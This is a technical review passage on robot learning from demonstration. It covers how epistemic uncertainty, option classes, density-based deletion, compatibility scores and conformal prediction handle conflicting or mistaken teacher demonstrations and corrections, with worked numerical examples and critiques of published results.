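A robot requests data for a particular state, and epistemic uncertainty depends mainly on which states the teacher has covered. In the exact calculation for the two-weight policy, the demonstrated actions don't affect the variance. Ten identical left turns and a mixture of five left and five right turns both give 0.01, as long as the assumed noise stays the same. The distance formula doesn't include actions either. Estimates of this kind can't reveal conflicting actions, just as Valletta's anchored ensemble failed to reveal conflicting labels.

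Keller and colleagues note that refitting the model with a new demonstration lowers the uncertainty score of its observation, whether or not the action was right. A bad input therefore makes its own state look familiar, so judging a recording requires an estimate from a model that hasn't trained on it.

With such an estimate, one can check whether the robot knows the state well enough for a deviating input to mean anything. The standardised residual needs only one more term:

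$$z = \frac{|a-\mu(s)|}{\sqrt{\sigma^2_{\text{aleatoric}}(s)+\sigma^2_{\text{epistemic}}(s)}}$$

Suppose a correction differs from the expected action by 1.8, and the teacher's usual variance is 0.1. In the familiar state of the two-weight policy, $z$ is 5.4, so the correction contradicts what the robot has learned and is worth checking. In the unvisited state, $z$ is only 1.2 because the robot's expected action was a guess, so the deviation is no evidence that the teacher made a mistake. The compatibility measure that Gandhi and colleagues use to screen new demonstrations makes a similar distinction.

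Overconfidence between groups of data is harmful here. The dropout estimate of 0.05 for the unvisited state would give $z = 4.6$, making a useful lesson look like a mistake.

High uncertainty is also a poor reason to delete a recording. Cui and colleagues removed the recordings that contained infractions from a set of human driving data and ranked the rest by uncertainty. Adding the most uncertain recordings to a small starter set gave a success rate of 51 percent in the new town, compared with 34 percent for the same amount of randomly chosen data and 40 percent for all the recordings.

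### Policies that generate actions from noise

Many recent policies don't output an expected action and a variance. Vision-language-action policies take camera images, a written instruction and the robot's joint readings, and many of them generate a short sequence of actions by flow matching. Starting from random noise $x_0$, the policy moves it in small steps along a learned velocity $u$ until it becomes an action:

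$$x_{i+1} = x_i + \Delta t\;u(x_i,t_i)$$

Different starting noise can lead to different actions. In Case A, where the teacher passed the obstacle five times on each side, half the samples should go left and half right. Their variance would be 1 even if the policy had learned the task perfectly. Samples may scatter just as widely in a state with no training data, because training did not determine which actions the noise should lead to in that state. The spread of one policy's samples therefore can't show whether the policy has learned several valid actions or does not know what to do. This may also affect VR-DAgger. Zurbrügg and colleagues do not specify whether its ten runs start from the same noise, and if the noise differs, the variance includes any alternatives that the teacher demonstrated.

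Comparing actions from two policies doesn't solve the problem if each starts from its own noise. Two identical policies that have both learned Case A would choose opposite sides half the time, with an average squared distance of 2 between their actions. Römer and colleagues compare the velocities instead. They fine-tune a pretrained policy twice on the same data in different random orders, and compute

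$$\mathrm{VFD} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{t}{1-t}\,\bigl\lVert u^{(1)}(x_t) - u^{(2)}(x_t)\bigr\rVert^2\right]$$

averaged over the starting noise and the steps, along the paths of both policies. Here $t$ runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for the finished action. Two policies that have both learned "half left, half right" have the same velocities, so their velocity-field disagreement (VFD) is 0. If one has learned "left" and the other "right", it is large.

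The simulated tests used LIBERO-Long, a set of ten household tasks. Across three policies, VFD had correlations between 0.44 and 0.71, where 1 would mean that success fell steadily as uncertainty rose. The entropy of the sampled actions had much lower correlations, from 0.31 down to −0.29, so for at least one policy success tended to rise with uncertainty. On a real robot, using VFD to choose 150 new demonstrations raised average success to 47 percent, compared with 39 percent for the next-best method.

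VFD also identified failing runs with a balanced accuracy of 72 percent, compared with 64 percent for the best alternative. Detectors that checked only for unfamiliar observations raised many more false alarms, because the policies often worked even with new objects in the scene.

Training a second policy takes a lot of compute, and in the real-robot test using one made each decision take about 1.5 times as long. Keller and colleagues found that their distance score, which needs only one policy, performed about as well as a two-policy ensemble and was up to 50 times faster to compute. They add that LIBERO mainly tests whether a score can distinguish tasks that the training data cover from tasks that they don't. Differences within a task are hard to test because the outcome of a run depends so much on chance. Task coverage probably also explains part of Römer's correlations, since the initial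 training data included only three of the ten tasks.

The Laplace approximation can underestimate uncertainty in these policies when it is applied step by step. BayesDiff, an earlier method, adds new uncertainty at each step as if the weights were independent of the partly formed action. Suppose the velocity has a standard deviation of 1 and the policy takes ten steps of 0.1. With one set of weights throughout, the error shifts the action in the same direction at every step, so the final variance is 1. If the errors were independent, they would partly cancel, and the variance would be $10 \times 0.1^2 = 0.1$. With a hundred steps it would be 0.01, although the uncertainty in the weights would be unchanged. Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues proved that this shrinkage occurs and corrected it by tracking how the action depends on the weights. In a small two-dimensional test with 100 steps, BayesDiff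 gave 1/46 of the correct variance, while their method came within 1 percent.

Even an ensemble of generative policies can disagree for several reasons at once. *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) links high uncertainty about speed to traffic lights and other road users' unpredictable movements. The researchers attributed high uncertainty about sideways movement to noisy labels in the expert's data. They found these labels by looking through examples and did not measure how often high uncertainty indicated a bad label.

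## Finding and removing conflicting demonstrations

High variance at a state doesn't determine how to handle the recordings there. If they conflict because several actions work equally well, the robot can keep all of those actions and pick one each time, or someone can remove the recordings of all but one action from the training data.

### Option classes

Chernova and Veloso kept all of the teacher's conflicting choices. Their robot chose from a short list of actions and requested another demonstration whenever its classifier had low confidence about the current state. If the teacher passed an obstacle sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right, the classifier's confidence stayed low there, so the robot kept requesting demonstrations indefinitely.

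Their remedy is an extra label, called an option class, that stands for a choice between several actions. Chernova (2009), in *Confidence-Based Robot Policy Learning from Demonstration*, describes the procedure:

1. Train the classifier and collect the recordings that it can't classify with confidence.
2. Compute the average distance between a recording and its nearest neighbour in the whole dataset, and multiply it by 1.5.
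3. Link uncertain recordings that lie closer together than this distance, so that they form groups.
4. If a group contains at least three recordings and more than one action, give all of them a new label such as "left or right".
5. Retrain the classifier with the new labels.

When the robot reaches a state labelled "left or right", it picks each side with probability proportional to how often the teacher chose it. The method restores the recordings' original labels after every round of training, so an option class that formed only because data were scarce can disappear once more demonstrations arrive.

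Chernova tested this on QRIO, a small humanoid robot that had to walk around a coloured post using three actions: forward, left and right. In 20 evaluations, each with 50 recorded attempts in a different random order, option classes raised the share of complete policies, meaning those confident in every state, from 20 to 90 percent. The average number of demonstrated actions fell from 100 to 67, mostly because the robot stopped asking about states where the teacher's choices overlapped. A complete policy does not guarantee that the robot avoids the post, but all three policies that Chernova ran on the real robot worked.

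The method assumes that every action in a group is correct. However, Chernova points out that the robot cannot tell whether a conflict comes from equivalent choices, sensor noise or human error. In Case B, the teacher steered left nine times and once steered towards the wall by mistake. An option class would keep the mistake as a valid choice, and the robot would drive into the wall about one time in ten.

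### Deleting all but one choice

Valletta and colleagues adapted the idea to neural networks and continuous actions. With continuous actions there are no labels to count. Steering commands of 0.61 and 0.63 are different numbers but the same choice, so the algorithm has to work out which actions belong together. It does this in six steps:

1. Train a mean-variance network on all the demonstrations and compute an uncertainty score for every recorded state.
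2. Flag the recordings whose score exceeds a threshold $\tau$.
3. Group the flagged recordings by state, using a clustering method called DBSCAN. It forms a cluster where at least three recordings lie within a radius of $\varepsilon m$ and leaves out isolated ones. Here $\varepsilon$ is the average distance between nearest neighbours in the data, and $m$ is a multiplier.
4. Estimate how densely the actions in each cluster are packed.
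5. Find the action with the highest density and delete every recording in the cluster whose action is more than a distance $r$ away from it.
6. Retrain the network on what remains.

Step 4 uses kernel density estimation, which places a small Gaussian on each of the $n$ recorded actions in the cluster and averages them:

$$\hat p(a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} K_h(a-a_i)$$

The bandwidth $h$ is the width of each Gaussian $K_h$. If the teacher went left in some demonstrations and right in others, $\hat p$ has two peaks, and the algorithm keeps the higher one. If the peaks are almost equal, which one is higher depends on chance, but this is harmless when both directions are correct.

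| Parameter | What it controls | Value |
|---|---|---|
| $\tau$ | uncertainty needed to flag a recording | 0.4 |
| $m$ | how far apart recordings in a cluster can be | 6 |
| $h$ | smoothing of the action density | 0.15 |
| $r$ | how far an action can be from the peak | 0.1 |

Valletta and colleagues chose all four values by hand, using plots of intermediate results, and kept them for both experiments. They acknowledge that this becomes impractical when the state has too many dimensions to plot. Their multiplier is four times Chernova's 1.5, probably because a continuously moving arm produces recordings that lie close together along each path, so the radius must be larger to reach the neighbouring demonstration.

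A small $r$ also removes ordinary variation. Suppose the actions in the chosen group scatter around the peak with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each of two dimensions. With $r = 0.1$, the algorithm would keep only 39 percent of them and delete the other 61 percent, even though all of them represent the same choice.

The damage is limited because the algorithm deletes individual time steps inside a cluster, never whole demonstrations. If it keeps the left turn in front of an obstacle and deletes the right turn, the time steps from further along the right-hand path stay in the data. A robot that someone pushes to the right would still have learned how to continue from there.

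### Tests on a robot arm

Valletta and colleagues tested the algorithm on a KUKA arm that moved in a plane parallel to a table with obstacles on it. The state was the two-dimensional position of the arm's end in that plane, and the action was its velocity in the plane. A person gave the demonstrations by remote control. Each policy had 20 trials, and a trial succeeded if the arm reached the goal without a collision.

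| Task | Demonstrations | Success with original data | Success after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One obstacle | 10 | 60% | 100% |
| Two obstacles | 8 | 0% | 100% |

With one obstacle, the algorithm found a single cluster near the starting positions. Sideways velocities there peaked at about 0.6 and −0.6, and the algorithm kept the peak at 0.6. The policy trained on the original data averaged the two, so the arm moved slowly or not at all, and it sometimes drifted away from the demonstrated paths.

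With two obstacles, clusters appeared at the start and between the obstacles. The arm gained speed on the way to the second obstacle, which made a collision more likely. The policy trained on the original data hit an obstacle in every trial.

These differences are too large to be luck, although a policy with a true success rate of 86 percent would still have about a 5 percent chance of succeeding 20 times in a row. Because the trials are repeated runs of one policy per dataset, they show that these policies worked but not how often the algorithm would clean a new dataset properly.

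The experiments compare deletion only with keeping every demonstration, and a policy that averages them is bound to struggle in front of an obstacle. They do not test alternatives such as a mixture density network or having a person delete the right turns by hand, which would not take long with ten demonstrations. The two-dimensional state also suits the method, because nearby positions usually require similar movements. Distances between camera images are much less meaningful, and Valletta and colleagues leave higher-dimensional data to future work.

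### What the simulations add

Valletta had tested an earlier version of the algorithm on more datasets, in simulations for a master's thesis. That version relabels recordings instead of deleting them, giving every recording in a cluster the most common action. This preserves the amount of data but introduces actions the teacher never demonstrated. For example, a right turn recorded slightly to the right of the obstacle's centre may become a left turn, which could be a bad choice from that position.

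In the main test, a simulated vehicle had to get past an obstacle. Valletta trained one policy on each of five datasets before correction and another after correction, then ran each policy 25 times. The table also gives the average conflict value for the vehicle's sideways movement, multiplied by 1,000.

| Dataset | Successes before | Successes after | Conflict before | Conflict after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
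| 1 | 24 | 25 | 4.62 | 2.58 |
| 2 | 24 | 25 | 4.30 | 2.79 |
| 3 | 19 | 25 | 4.92 | 2.31 |
| 4 | 18 | 25 | 4.87 | 2.49 |
| 5 | 22 | 25 | 4.43 | 2.22 |

Policies trained on the original data succeeded in 107 of 125 runs, and those trained on the corrected data succeeded in all 125. The two datasets with the most conflict also led to the most failures. The improvement is much smaller than on the real arm because the averaged policies already succeeded 86 percent of the time.

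The correction was less reliable than these results suggest. When Valletta applied the algorithm five times to each of five datasets, it removed every conflict in only 14 of the 25 attempts. When he applied it after each new demonstration, it removed them all in 15 of 25. In a few of the failures, only one or two conflicting points remained. The results varied from run to run because the variance network starts from random weights. The hardest dataset had one conflicting path that lay apart from the rest, and the network often gave that path low uncertainty.

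Valletta found more generally that the algorithm tends to detect the largest conflict and miss smaller ones. Valletta attributes this to the variance network and its limited training time, but it would also happen because the algorithm rescales the uncertainty scores to run from 0 to 1 before comparing them with the threshold. Suppose the teacher splits evenly between +1 and −1 in one region and between +1 and 0 in another. The variances are 1 and 0.25, so with a threshold of 0.4 the algorithm would flag only the larger conflict, even if the network estimated both variances perfectly.

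Case B would fall just short of the threshold for the same reason. Its variance is 0.36, so the slip would go undetected if the data also contained an even split between hard left and hard right. The later paper doesn't mention rescaling, but its method may have included it. Without it, an even split between velocities of 0.6 and −0.6, which also has a variance of 0.36, would fall below the threshold of 0.4 unless the actions scattered quite widely around the two peaks.

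Running the algorithm again on the corrected data can help. In one test, the first pass removed a conflict in the centre, and the second detected two smaller ones at the sides. But with rescaled scores, the most uncertain state always scores 1, even when no conflicts are left. Further passes would then start to alter good recordings, so someone has to decide when to stop.

Valletta also simulated a six-joint robot arm that learned from corrections through HG-DAgger. The predicted actions were clearer and more consistent with the corrected data, but the network missed some visible conflicts because its training was kept short to avoid making the teacher wait. The thesis doesn't give success rates for this test.

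### When the densest action is the wrong one

The algorithm has no information about whether an action works. Valletta and colleagues justify keeping the most frequent choice by assuming all the choices are equally good, in which case any rule for picking one would work. If some choices are better than others, the algorithm can make the data worse.

Suppose six of ten teachers misjudge the distance and steer into the wall, while four steer away from it. The algorithm deletes the four correct actions. This removes the conflict that served as a warning. The remaining recordings agree, so the retrained network has a low variance there, and anyone relying on the uncertainty estimate would have no reason to check those recordings again.

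The algorithm can favor the wrong action even when fewer teachers choose it, because it counts recorded actions, and hesitant teachers produce more of them. If the software records ten actions per second, six good demonstrations that each cross the region in one second produce 60 recorded actions, while four bad ones that each take two seconds produce 80.

Density also depends on how tightly the actions cluster. Suppose six recordings scatter around the correct action with a standard deviation of 0.3, and four lie within about 0.05 of a wrong one. With a bandwidth of 0.15, the density peaks at roughly 0.7 near the correct action and 1.0 near the wrong one, so the algorithm keeps the wrong action. This could happen if the wrong action is to push the joystick as far as it will go, since such recordings are nearly identical.

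Often all the demonstrated strategies work for the teacher, but some are less reliable for the robot. *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience* (Chen, Lessing and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of picking up a spoon by the edge of its head. A person can do this, but the spoon may slip out of a robot's gripper. Since every demonstration succeeds, neither frequency nor variance can show which grip is better for the robot.

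Their method, Demo-SCORE, uses the robot's own results instead:

1. Train a policy on all the demonstrations and let the robot attempt the task with versions of the policy saved at different stages of training.
2. Train a small classifier to predict, from the robot's state, whether an attempt will succeed. Check it on attempts by a different version of the policy.
3. Average the classifier's predictions over each demonstration, and discard demonstrations that score below a threshold.
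4. Train a new policy on the rest.

This raised success rates by 15 to 35 percentage points compared with using all the demonstrations. The method requires recording whether each attempt succeeded, but fewer than 100 attempts can be enough. When teachers' choices differ in quality, this is a much better test than counting how often teachers made each one.

Another problem arises when a task contains several conflicts, because the algorithm resolves each cluster separately. This was safe in the test with two obstacles, since the arm could pass the second on either side whichever way it had passed the first. Other choices depend on each other. For example, *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, mentions that a person can grasp a cup by its handle or its rim. Suppose the two grips need different wrist movements for pouring, and the recorded state doesn't include the grip. If most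 teachers use the handle but those who use the rim pour more slowly, the algorithm may keep the handle grip with the rim grip's wrist movement.

The same thing can happen within a single conflict. If the multiplier $m$ is too small, DBSCAN splits one region into several clusters, and the algorithm may choose left in one and right in the next. A very high threshold had a similar effect in one of Valletta's simulations, which ended with an area of +1 next to an area of −1. Valletta expected a robot trained on this data to move back and forth between the two areas, at least for a while.

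Deleting whole demonstrations would avoid such mismatches, but it discards a lot of data. With two obstacles and two ways past each, there are four possible routes. If the eight demonstrations covered them equally, keeping only one route would leave two demonstrations.

### Whether the policy can simply learn every choice

Much of the work of finding and removing conflicting demonstrations may be unnecessary. Policies trained with squared error average conflicting actions, but other kinds, including diffusion and flow-matching policies, don't have to. *Physical AI* cites an insertion task with a one-millimetre tolerance, in which a policy that learned to score candidate actions succeeded 83.3 percent of the time, compared with 6.7 percent for squared-error regression.

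Deleting conflicting demonstrations can also remove useful alternatives. Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* that a robot arm whose policy has learned only one joint configuration for a task has no alternative when an obstacle or joint limit rules that configuration out. However, an alternative helps only if the robot can tell which option is blocked. A policy that picks left or right at random will still go left half the time when the left side is blocked, unless it recognises the blockage or another program rejects the choice.

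For many tasks, a robot needs to learn only one way of doing them. Datres and colleagues trained several policies on a real surgical robot to grasp tissue in two different ways. The regression policy averaged the two and never succeeded. One of the generative policies collapsed during training and used only one of them, but it still succeeded 85 percent of the time. The collapse had much the same effect as removing the demonstrations of the other way, and it did far less harm than averaging.

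Valletta and colleagues mention methods designed to produce this kind of collapse by minimising the reverse KL divergence. Ordinary training penalises a policy for giving a low probability to something the teacher did, so a single Gaussian has to cover both turns. With reverse KL, the penalty is for doing things the teacher never did, so the Gaussian covers only one. No data have to be deleted, but Valletta and colleagues describe the optimisation as difficult.

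A policy that can represent several choices may still represent them badly. Diffusion and flow policies usually turn random noise into an action through a continuous function. If some noise values lead to a left turn around an obstacle and others to a right turn, values in between must lead to actions in between, such as driving into the obstacle. A function that changes steeply can make this in-between region very narrow, but training may not produce one. Datres and colleagues tested a flow policy on simulated navigation tasks. It succeeded in 100 percent of runs with two possible routes and 99 percent with four, but in only 47 and 41 percent on two tasks with sixteen routes, although it had learned nearly all of the routes. These policies can therefore easily handle a single obstacle.

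The robot also has to stick to its choice. If it chooses a side independently four times while approaching an obstacle, with an even chance of each, it picks the same side every time in only one run out of eight. In practice, the first step to one side usually changes the state enough to favour that side, and planning several actions at once also helps. Even so, *Diffusion-2BC* (2026) found that a basic diffusion policy for driving could produce both left and right turns but was inconsistent in complex city traffic when it had no route to follow.

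The success of diffusion and flow policies on standard benchmarks is little evidence of how they handle conflicting demonstrations. *Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman et al., 2025) compared flow policies with regression policies of the same architecture on 28 benchmarks and found similar results on most of them. The paper also tested replacing the flow policy's sampled action with the average of 64 samples. Averaging should have ruined a policy that had learned separate left and right turns, but success on three tasks fell by only 2 to 4 percentage points. When the policy had to push a T-shaped block into place, one of the three tasks, all the sampled actions went to the same side even from a symmetrical position. The paper attributes the advantage of flow policies on high-precision tasks to computing the action in several steps and adding noise during training.

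The benchmarks may contain few conflicts. Datres and colleagues estimated that five common benchmarks average between 1.0 and 1.25 distinct choices per state, compared with up to 2.3 for the tissue-grasping data. A low average does not rule out conflicts that matter, since a dataset with two choices in 5 percent of its states has an average of only 1.05. In the KUKA test with one obstacle, the conflict was confined to the area around the start, and the averaged policy still failed 40 percent of the time. But regression did well on the benchmarks, so any conflicts in them were probably harmless.

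None of this helps when some of the choices are bad. Chen and colleagues' initial policies could represent several strategies, but they copied the unreliable ones along with the good ones, which is why filtering improved them so much. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, a 2026 thesis, reports the same result with a diffusion policy on a real Franka arm. The policies improved when its selection method, Cupid, kept only a third of the demonstrations. Cupid favoured the better demonstrations in one task and the more robust strategy in another.

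There is therefore little reason to delete equivalent choices if the policy can represent them and there are enough demonstrations to learn them from. With ten demonstrations and a small regression network, deleting them is an easy fix. Unreliable choices are worth filtering out with any policy, but filtering them requires information about results, which a variance estimate doesn't contain.

Even then, a bad demonstration may be partly useful. *X-Diffusion* (2025) trained robots on recordings of people doing tasks by hand, some of which a robot could not physically copy. Removing those recordings gave better policies than using all of them. But the best results on every task came from using human recordings only at the noisier stages of diffusion training, where the added noise hides the differences between human and robot movements. This let the robot learn roughly where to move without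 copying the person's exact movements.

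## Checking a new demonstration or correction against what has been learned

If the robot already has a trained policy, software can compare each new action with that policy's prediction before adding it to the training data, while the person who gave the action is still there and can try again.

Gandhi and colleagues built such a check for tasks with several teachers. One proficient operator gives the base demonstrations, which train an ensemble of five networks, the base policy. When someone else demonstrates the task, the software computes two numbers at each time step. The first is the squared error between the person's action $a$ and the base policy's prediction. The second is the state's novelty, which is the standard deviation of the five networks' predictions. The compatibility score combines them:

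$$M = \begin{cases} 1-\min\left(\dfrac{(\pi_{\text{base}}(s)-a)^2}{\lambda},\,1\right) & \text{if novelty}(s)<\eta \\[2ex] 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the squared error at which the score reaches 0, and $\eta$ is the novelty at which a state starts to count as unfamiliar.

Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.4 and $\eta$ is 0.05, and the base policy predicts hard left (+1) in front of an obstacle, with a novelty of 0.02. A newcomer who steers at +0.6 has a squared error of 0.16 and scores 0.6, while one who drives straight ahead has a squared error of 1 and scores 0. If the novelty were 0.06, both would score 1, because the state would count as unfamiliar.

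The standardised residual with an epistemic term and the compatibility score both allow for unfamiliar states. The residual changes gradually, whereas the compatibility score for driving straight ahead jumps from 0 to 1 when the novelty rises from 0.049 to 0.051. The compatibility score also averages errors over all the joints, so an error of 1 in a single joint of a seven-joint arm still scores 0.64.

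A more serious weakness is that the score ignores how much the base teacher's own actions vary. In Case A, where the teacher passed the obstacle five times on each side, all five networks would predict 0 with little disagreement. A newcomer who turned left would score 0, although the base teacher did so half the time, while one who drove into the obstacle would score 1. The base demonstrations therefore need to avoid such conflicts, which is more likely if they come from one consistent operator.

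Gandhi and colleagues set the thresholds using one demonstration they knew was compatible and one they knew was incompatible. They plotted every time step by its error and novelty, and fitted limits that separated the two demonstrations. Across three simulated tasks, $\lambda$ was 0.35 or 0.4 and $\eta$ was 0.05 or 0.06. They also tried a mixture density network in place of the ensemble, but its uncertainty estimates tended to collapse to a constant, so it couldn't distinguish new states from familiar ones.

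### Filtering newcomers' demonstrations

The first test used existing recordings of three simulated tasks: putting a square nut on a peg, putting a round nut on a peg, and placing a hammer in a drawer. Gandhi and colleagues added one operator's demonstrations at a time to the base set, with and without filtering out incompatible samples. They added 50 demonstrations to a base set of 50 for the square nut, 10 to a base set of 30 for the round nut, and 5 to a base set of 25 for the hammer. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over three training runs.

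| Added demonstrations | Square Nut, all | Square Nut, filtered | Round Nut, all | Round Nut, filtered | Hammer, all | Hammer, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base policy) | 38.7 | – | 13.3 | – | 24.7 | – |
| Operator 1 | 54.3 | 61.0 | 26.7 | 32.0 | 38.0 | 39.7 |
| Operator 2 | 40.3 | 42.0 | 22.0 | 26.7 | 33.3 | 32.7 |
| Operator 3 | 37.3 | 42.7 | 17.3 | 18.0 | 8.0 | 12.0 |
| Operator 4 | 27.3 | 37.3 | 7.3 | 13.3 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

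Filtering raised the success rate in ten of the twelve cases. The paper also claims that the filtered data give a policy at least as good as the base policy, but this is wrong for three of the twelve. One of them, Operator 4 on Square Nut, is only 1.4 points short, which is within the variation between training runs. The other two are clear failures. On the hammer task, Operator 4's five demonstrations reduced success from 24.7 to 4.0 percent, and filtering them made no difference, so it would have been much better to discard all five.

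Gandhi and colleagues don't explain these failures. The harmful actions may have been in states unfamiliar to the base policy, where the score accepts everything. They also don't compare the score with deleting samples at random. When an operator's data make the policy worse, removing any of it may help, so some of the improvement may depend little on which samples the score picked.

The largest gains on the two nut tasks came from Operator 1, who according to the paper also gave the base demonstrations. Filtering Operator 1's data still raised success on Square Nut from 54.3 to 61.0 percent, which suggests that filtering by the score also removes occasional departures from a teacher's own style.

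### Guiding people while they demonstrate

Gandhi and colleagues then used the score to guide new teachers:

1. The person watches five examples in the base operator's style.
2. While they demonstrate, an indicator turns green for compatible actions and red for incompatible ones.
3. The software rejects the demonstration if the number of actions with a score of 0 exceeds 5 percent of its length. For an 87-step demonstration, the base operator's average on Round Nut, that allows four such actions.
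4. After a rejection, the software shows the three stretches with the worst average scores, along with a base demonstration that passes through similar states. The person then tries again.

The user studies compared this with letting people demonstrate without guidance. In the food-plating task, participants moved a real Franka arm by hand to lift a pan and slide a fried egg onto a plate. The table again gives success rates in percent.

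| Task | Participants | Base policy | Unguided | Unguided, then filtered | Guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round Nut | 16 | 13.3 | 9.6 | 9.7 | 15.7 |
| Hammer Placement | 4 | 24.7 | 20.8 | 22.0 | 31.8 |
| Food plating | 4 | 60.0 | 30.0 | – | 85.0 |

Filtering the unguided demonstrations afterwards hardly helped, and the policies still did worse on average than the base policy. This is further evidence against the paper's claim, although only the Round Nut result is new. The four unguided success rates on the hammer task are identical to those in the earlier table, so they presumably come from the same recordings.

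Guidance worked better than no guidance in the Round Nut study, which randomly assigned participants to the two conditions. Five of the eight unguided participants made the policy worse than the base policy, compared with two of the eight guided ones.

In the food-plating task, the base operator always tilted the pan forwards, but some newcomers tilted it sideways. A policy trained on both styles moved sideways and forwards before failing. With guidance, five demonstrations from each person raised average success from 60 to 85 percent.

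However, all participants in the food-plating and hammer studies gave their unguided demonstrations first, so they had more practice by the time they received guidance. The guidance also combined example videos, a live indicator and rejections. Just watching the base operator might have produced much of the improvement, and the studies can't separate that effect from the score's.

A smaller test used HG-DAgger, where people took over only when the robot seemed to need help. Guidance improved the policy for three of four operators, but made it so much worse for the fourth that the average was 25.7 percent both with and without guidance. Every operator's unguided corrections improved on the base policy's 13.3 percent. Gandhi and colleagues found that the robot needed help in only a few critical states, such as picking up the nut. Short corrections in those states give operators little chance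 to introduce a conflicting style, so checking them for compatibility may be less useful than checking full demonstrations.

### Pushes that no objective explains

A person can also correct a robot arm by pushing it. One push shows that the robot should do something differently, but the robot has to infer what. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) studies robots that infer an objective, a weighted sum of features such as the cup's distance from the table and its distance from a laptop. The weights $\theta$ describe how much the person cares about each feature.

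Suppose the robot's only feature is the distance to the table, and a person twists the gripper to keep a cup upright. No value of $\theta$ describes what the person wants. An ordinary learning rule will still find the value that best fits the correction, so the robot may start carrying the cup at a different height.

Bobu and colleagues detect this using a common model of human behaviour, in which people usually choose inputs $u$ that have a low cost $C_\theta$ under their objective:

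$$P(u \mid \theta,\beta) \propto e^{-\beta\,C_\theta(u)}$$

The number $\beta$ represents how closely the person's actions follow the objective. The actions are random at $\beta = 0$ and become closer to perfect as $\beta$ grows. Most methods fix $\beta$ in advance, but this one estimates it along with $\theta$ using Bayes' theorem.

If a person chooses between two paths whose costs differ by 3 under some objective, the model gives the higher-cost path a probability of 5 percent with $\beta = 1$ and 50 percent with $\beta = 0$. If the person takes that path, $\beta = 0$ becomes about ten times more plausible relative to $\beta = 1$ than before. When this happens for every objective the robot can represent, none of them explains the input.

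The full calculation is too slow to run while someone is pushing the arm, so Bobu and colleagues use a shortcut. They compare the push $u$ with $u^*$, the gentlest push that would have changed the features by the same amount:

$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\lambda\bigl(\lVert u\rVert^2-\lVert u^*\rVert^2\bigr)}$$

Here $k$ is the number of action dimensions and $\lambda$ is now the weight of the penalty on effort. Suppose $k = 7$, $\lambda = 1$ and the gentlest push has a size of 3. A push of size 3.2, mostly straight towards the table, gives a $\hat\beta$ of 2.8. A push of size 5, mostly sideways, gives 0.22, because most of the effort had no effect on the robot's features.

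The software converts $\hat\beta$ into a weight $w$ between 0 and 1, using earlier pushes for which the researchers knew whether the robot had the relevant feature. It then updates the objective by

$$\theta' = \theta - \alpha\,w\,\bigl(\Phi(x_D)-\Phi(x_R)\bigr)$$

where $\Phi(x_R)$ contains the features of the robot's planned path, $\Phi(x_D)$ those of the path after the push, and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. With $w = 1$ this is the ordinary rule, and with $w = 0$ the robot learns nothing from the push.

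Twelve people tested the method on a real robot arm that carried a cup either too high or at the wrong angle. In half of the tasks, the robot lacked the feature they were correcting. In those tasks, the method ended up significantly closer to the desired behaviour than the ordinary rule, and participants reported less unwanted learning. When the robot had the right feature, the two methods performed about equally well. But the method can't teach the robot the missing feature, so the robot still doesn't hold the cup upright.

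A low $\hat\beta$ may mean that the person pushed clumsily, or that they made a sensible correction the robot had no way to represent. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that the method can confuse the two. The method can also miss real mistakes, because accidentally knocking the arm straight down is a very efficient way to push it towards the table.

Sometimes the wrong objective fits the input well. In another test, people demonstrated how to keep a cup away from their body, but the robot had no feature for distance from the body. Some of their paths also happened to avoid a laptop, so the robot inferred with high confidence that they cared about the laptop. Bobu and colleagues expect this problem to get worse with more flexible models, which can nearly always fit a single input with some objective. A robot with a neural network as its objective would therefore need many varied corrections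 to detect that something was missing.

### Teachers who change their minds

People's preferences can change while they teach. Losey and O'Malley (2018), in *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections*, handle this with a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a changing quantity from noisy measurements. In the simplest case, with one preference that the corrections reveal directly, each correction moves the estimate by a fraction

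$$K = \frac{P+M}{P+M+N}$$

of the difference between the correction and the current estimate. $P$ is the uncertainty about the preference, $M$ is how much the preference may drift between corrections, and $N$ is the noise in the corrections. With $P = N = 1$ and no drift, the first correction counts for a half, the second for a third and the tenth for only an eleventh. If $M$ is 0.1, the fraction never falls below about 0.27, so the robot can still follow a teacher whose preferences change.

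In simulations, this method learned faster than one without an uncertainty estimate, even though the simulated corrections had a bias that the filter doesn't account for. But the filter can't identify a suspicious correction, because its uncertainty after a correction doesn't depend on what the correction was. Losey and O'Malley use this property to calculate in advance which situation would be most informative to show the teacher.

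Ensembles have a similar problem. If a teacher changes strategy in a familiar state, the networks still agree on the old action. Zhao argues in *Towards Proactive Robot Learners that Ask for Help* that estimates based on the training data can quickly become uncalibrated when the user's intentions change, and that the robot should update them using the feedback it receives while working.

Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, do this with conformal prediction, a family of methods that put a range around a model's prediction and adjust its width until it contains the right answer as often as required. Their algorithm, ConformalDAgger, puts a range around the robot's action and updates its width $q$ whenever the teacher's action is available:

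$$\Delta q = \frac{\gamma_t\,(e_t-\alpha)}{p_t}$$

Here $\Delta q$ is the change in the width, $e_t$ is 1 if the teacher's action fell outside the range and 0 if it fell inside, and $p_t$ is the probability that the teacher would give an action at that step. The target error rate is $\alpha$, and $\gamma_t$ is the step size.

If $\alpha$ is 0.1, $\gamma_t$ is 0.01 and the teacher always gives an action, each miss widens the range by 0.009 and each hit narrows it by 0.001. The width is stable when one action in ten falls outside. If the teacher gives an action only one time in five, each step is five times as large, to make up for the missing feedback. When the range becomes too wide, the robot asks for help. (The paper's definition of a miss for the robot has the inequality the wrong way round. Someone who copied it into code would get a range that widens when the prediction is right.)

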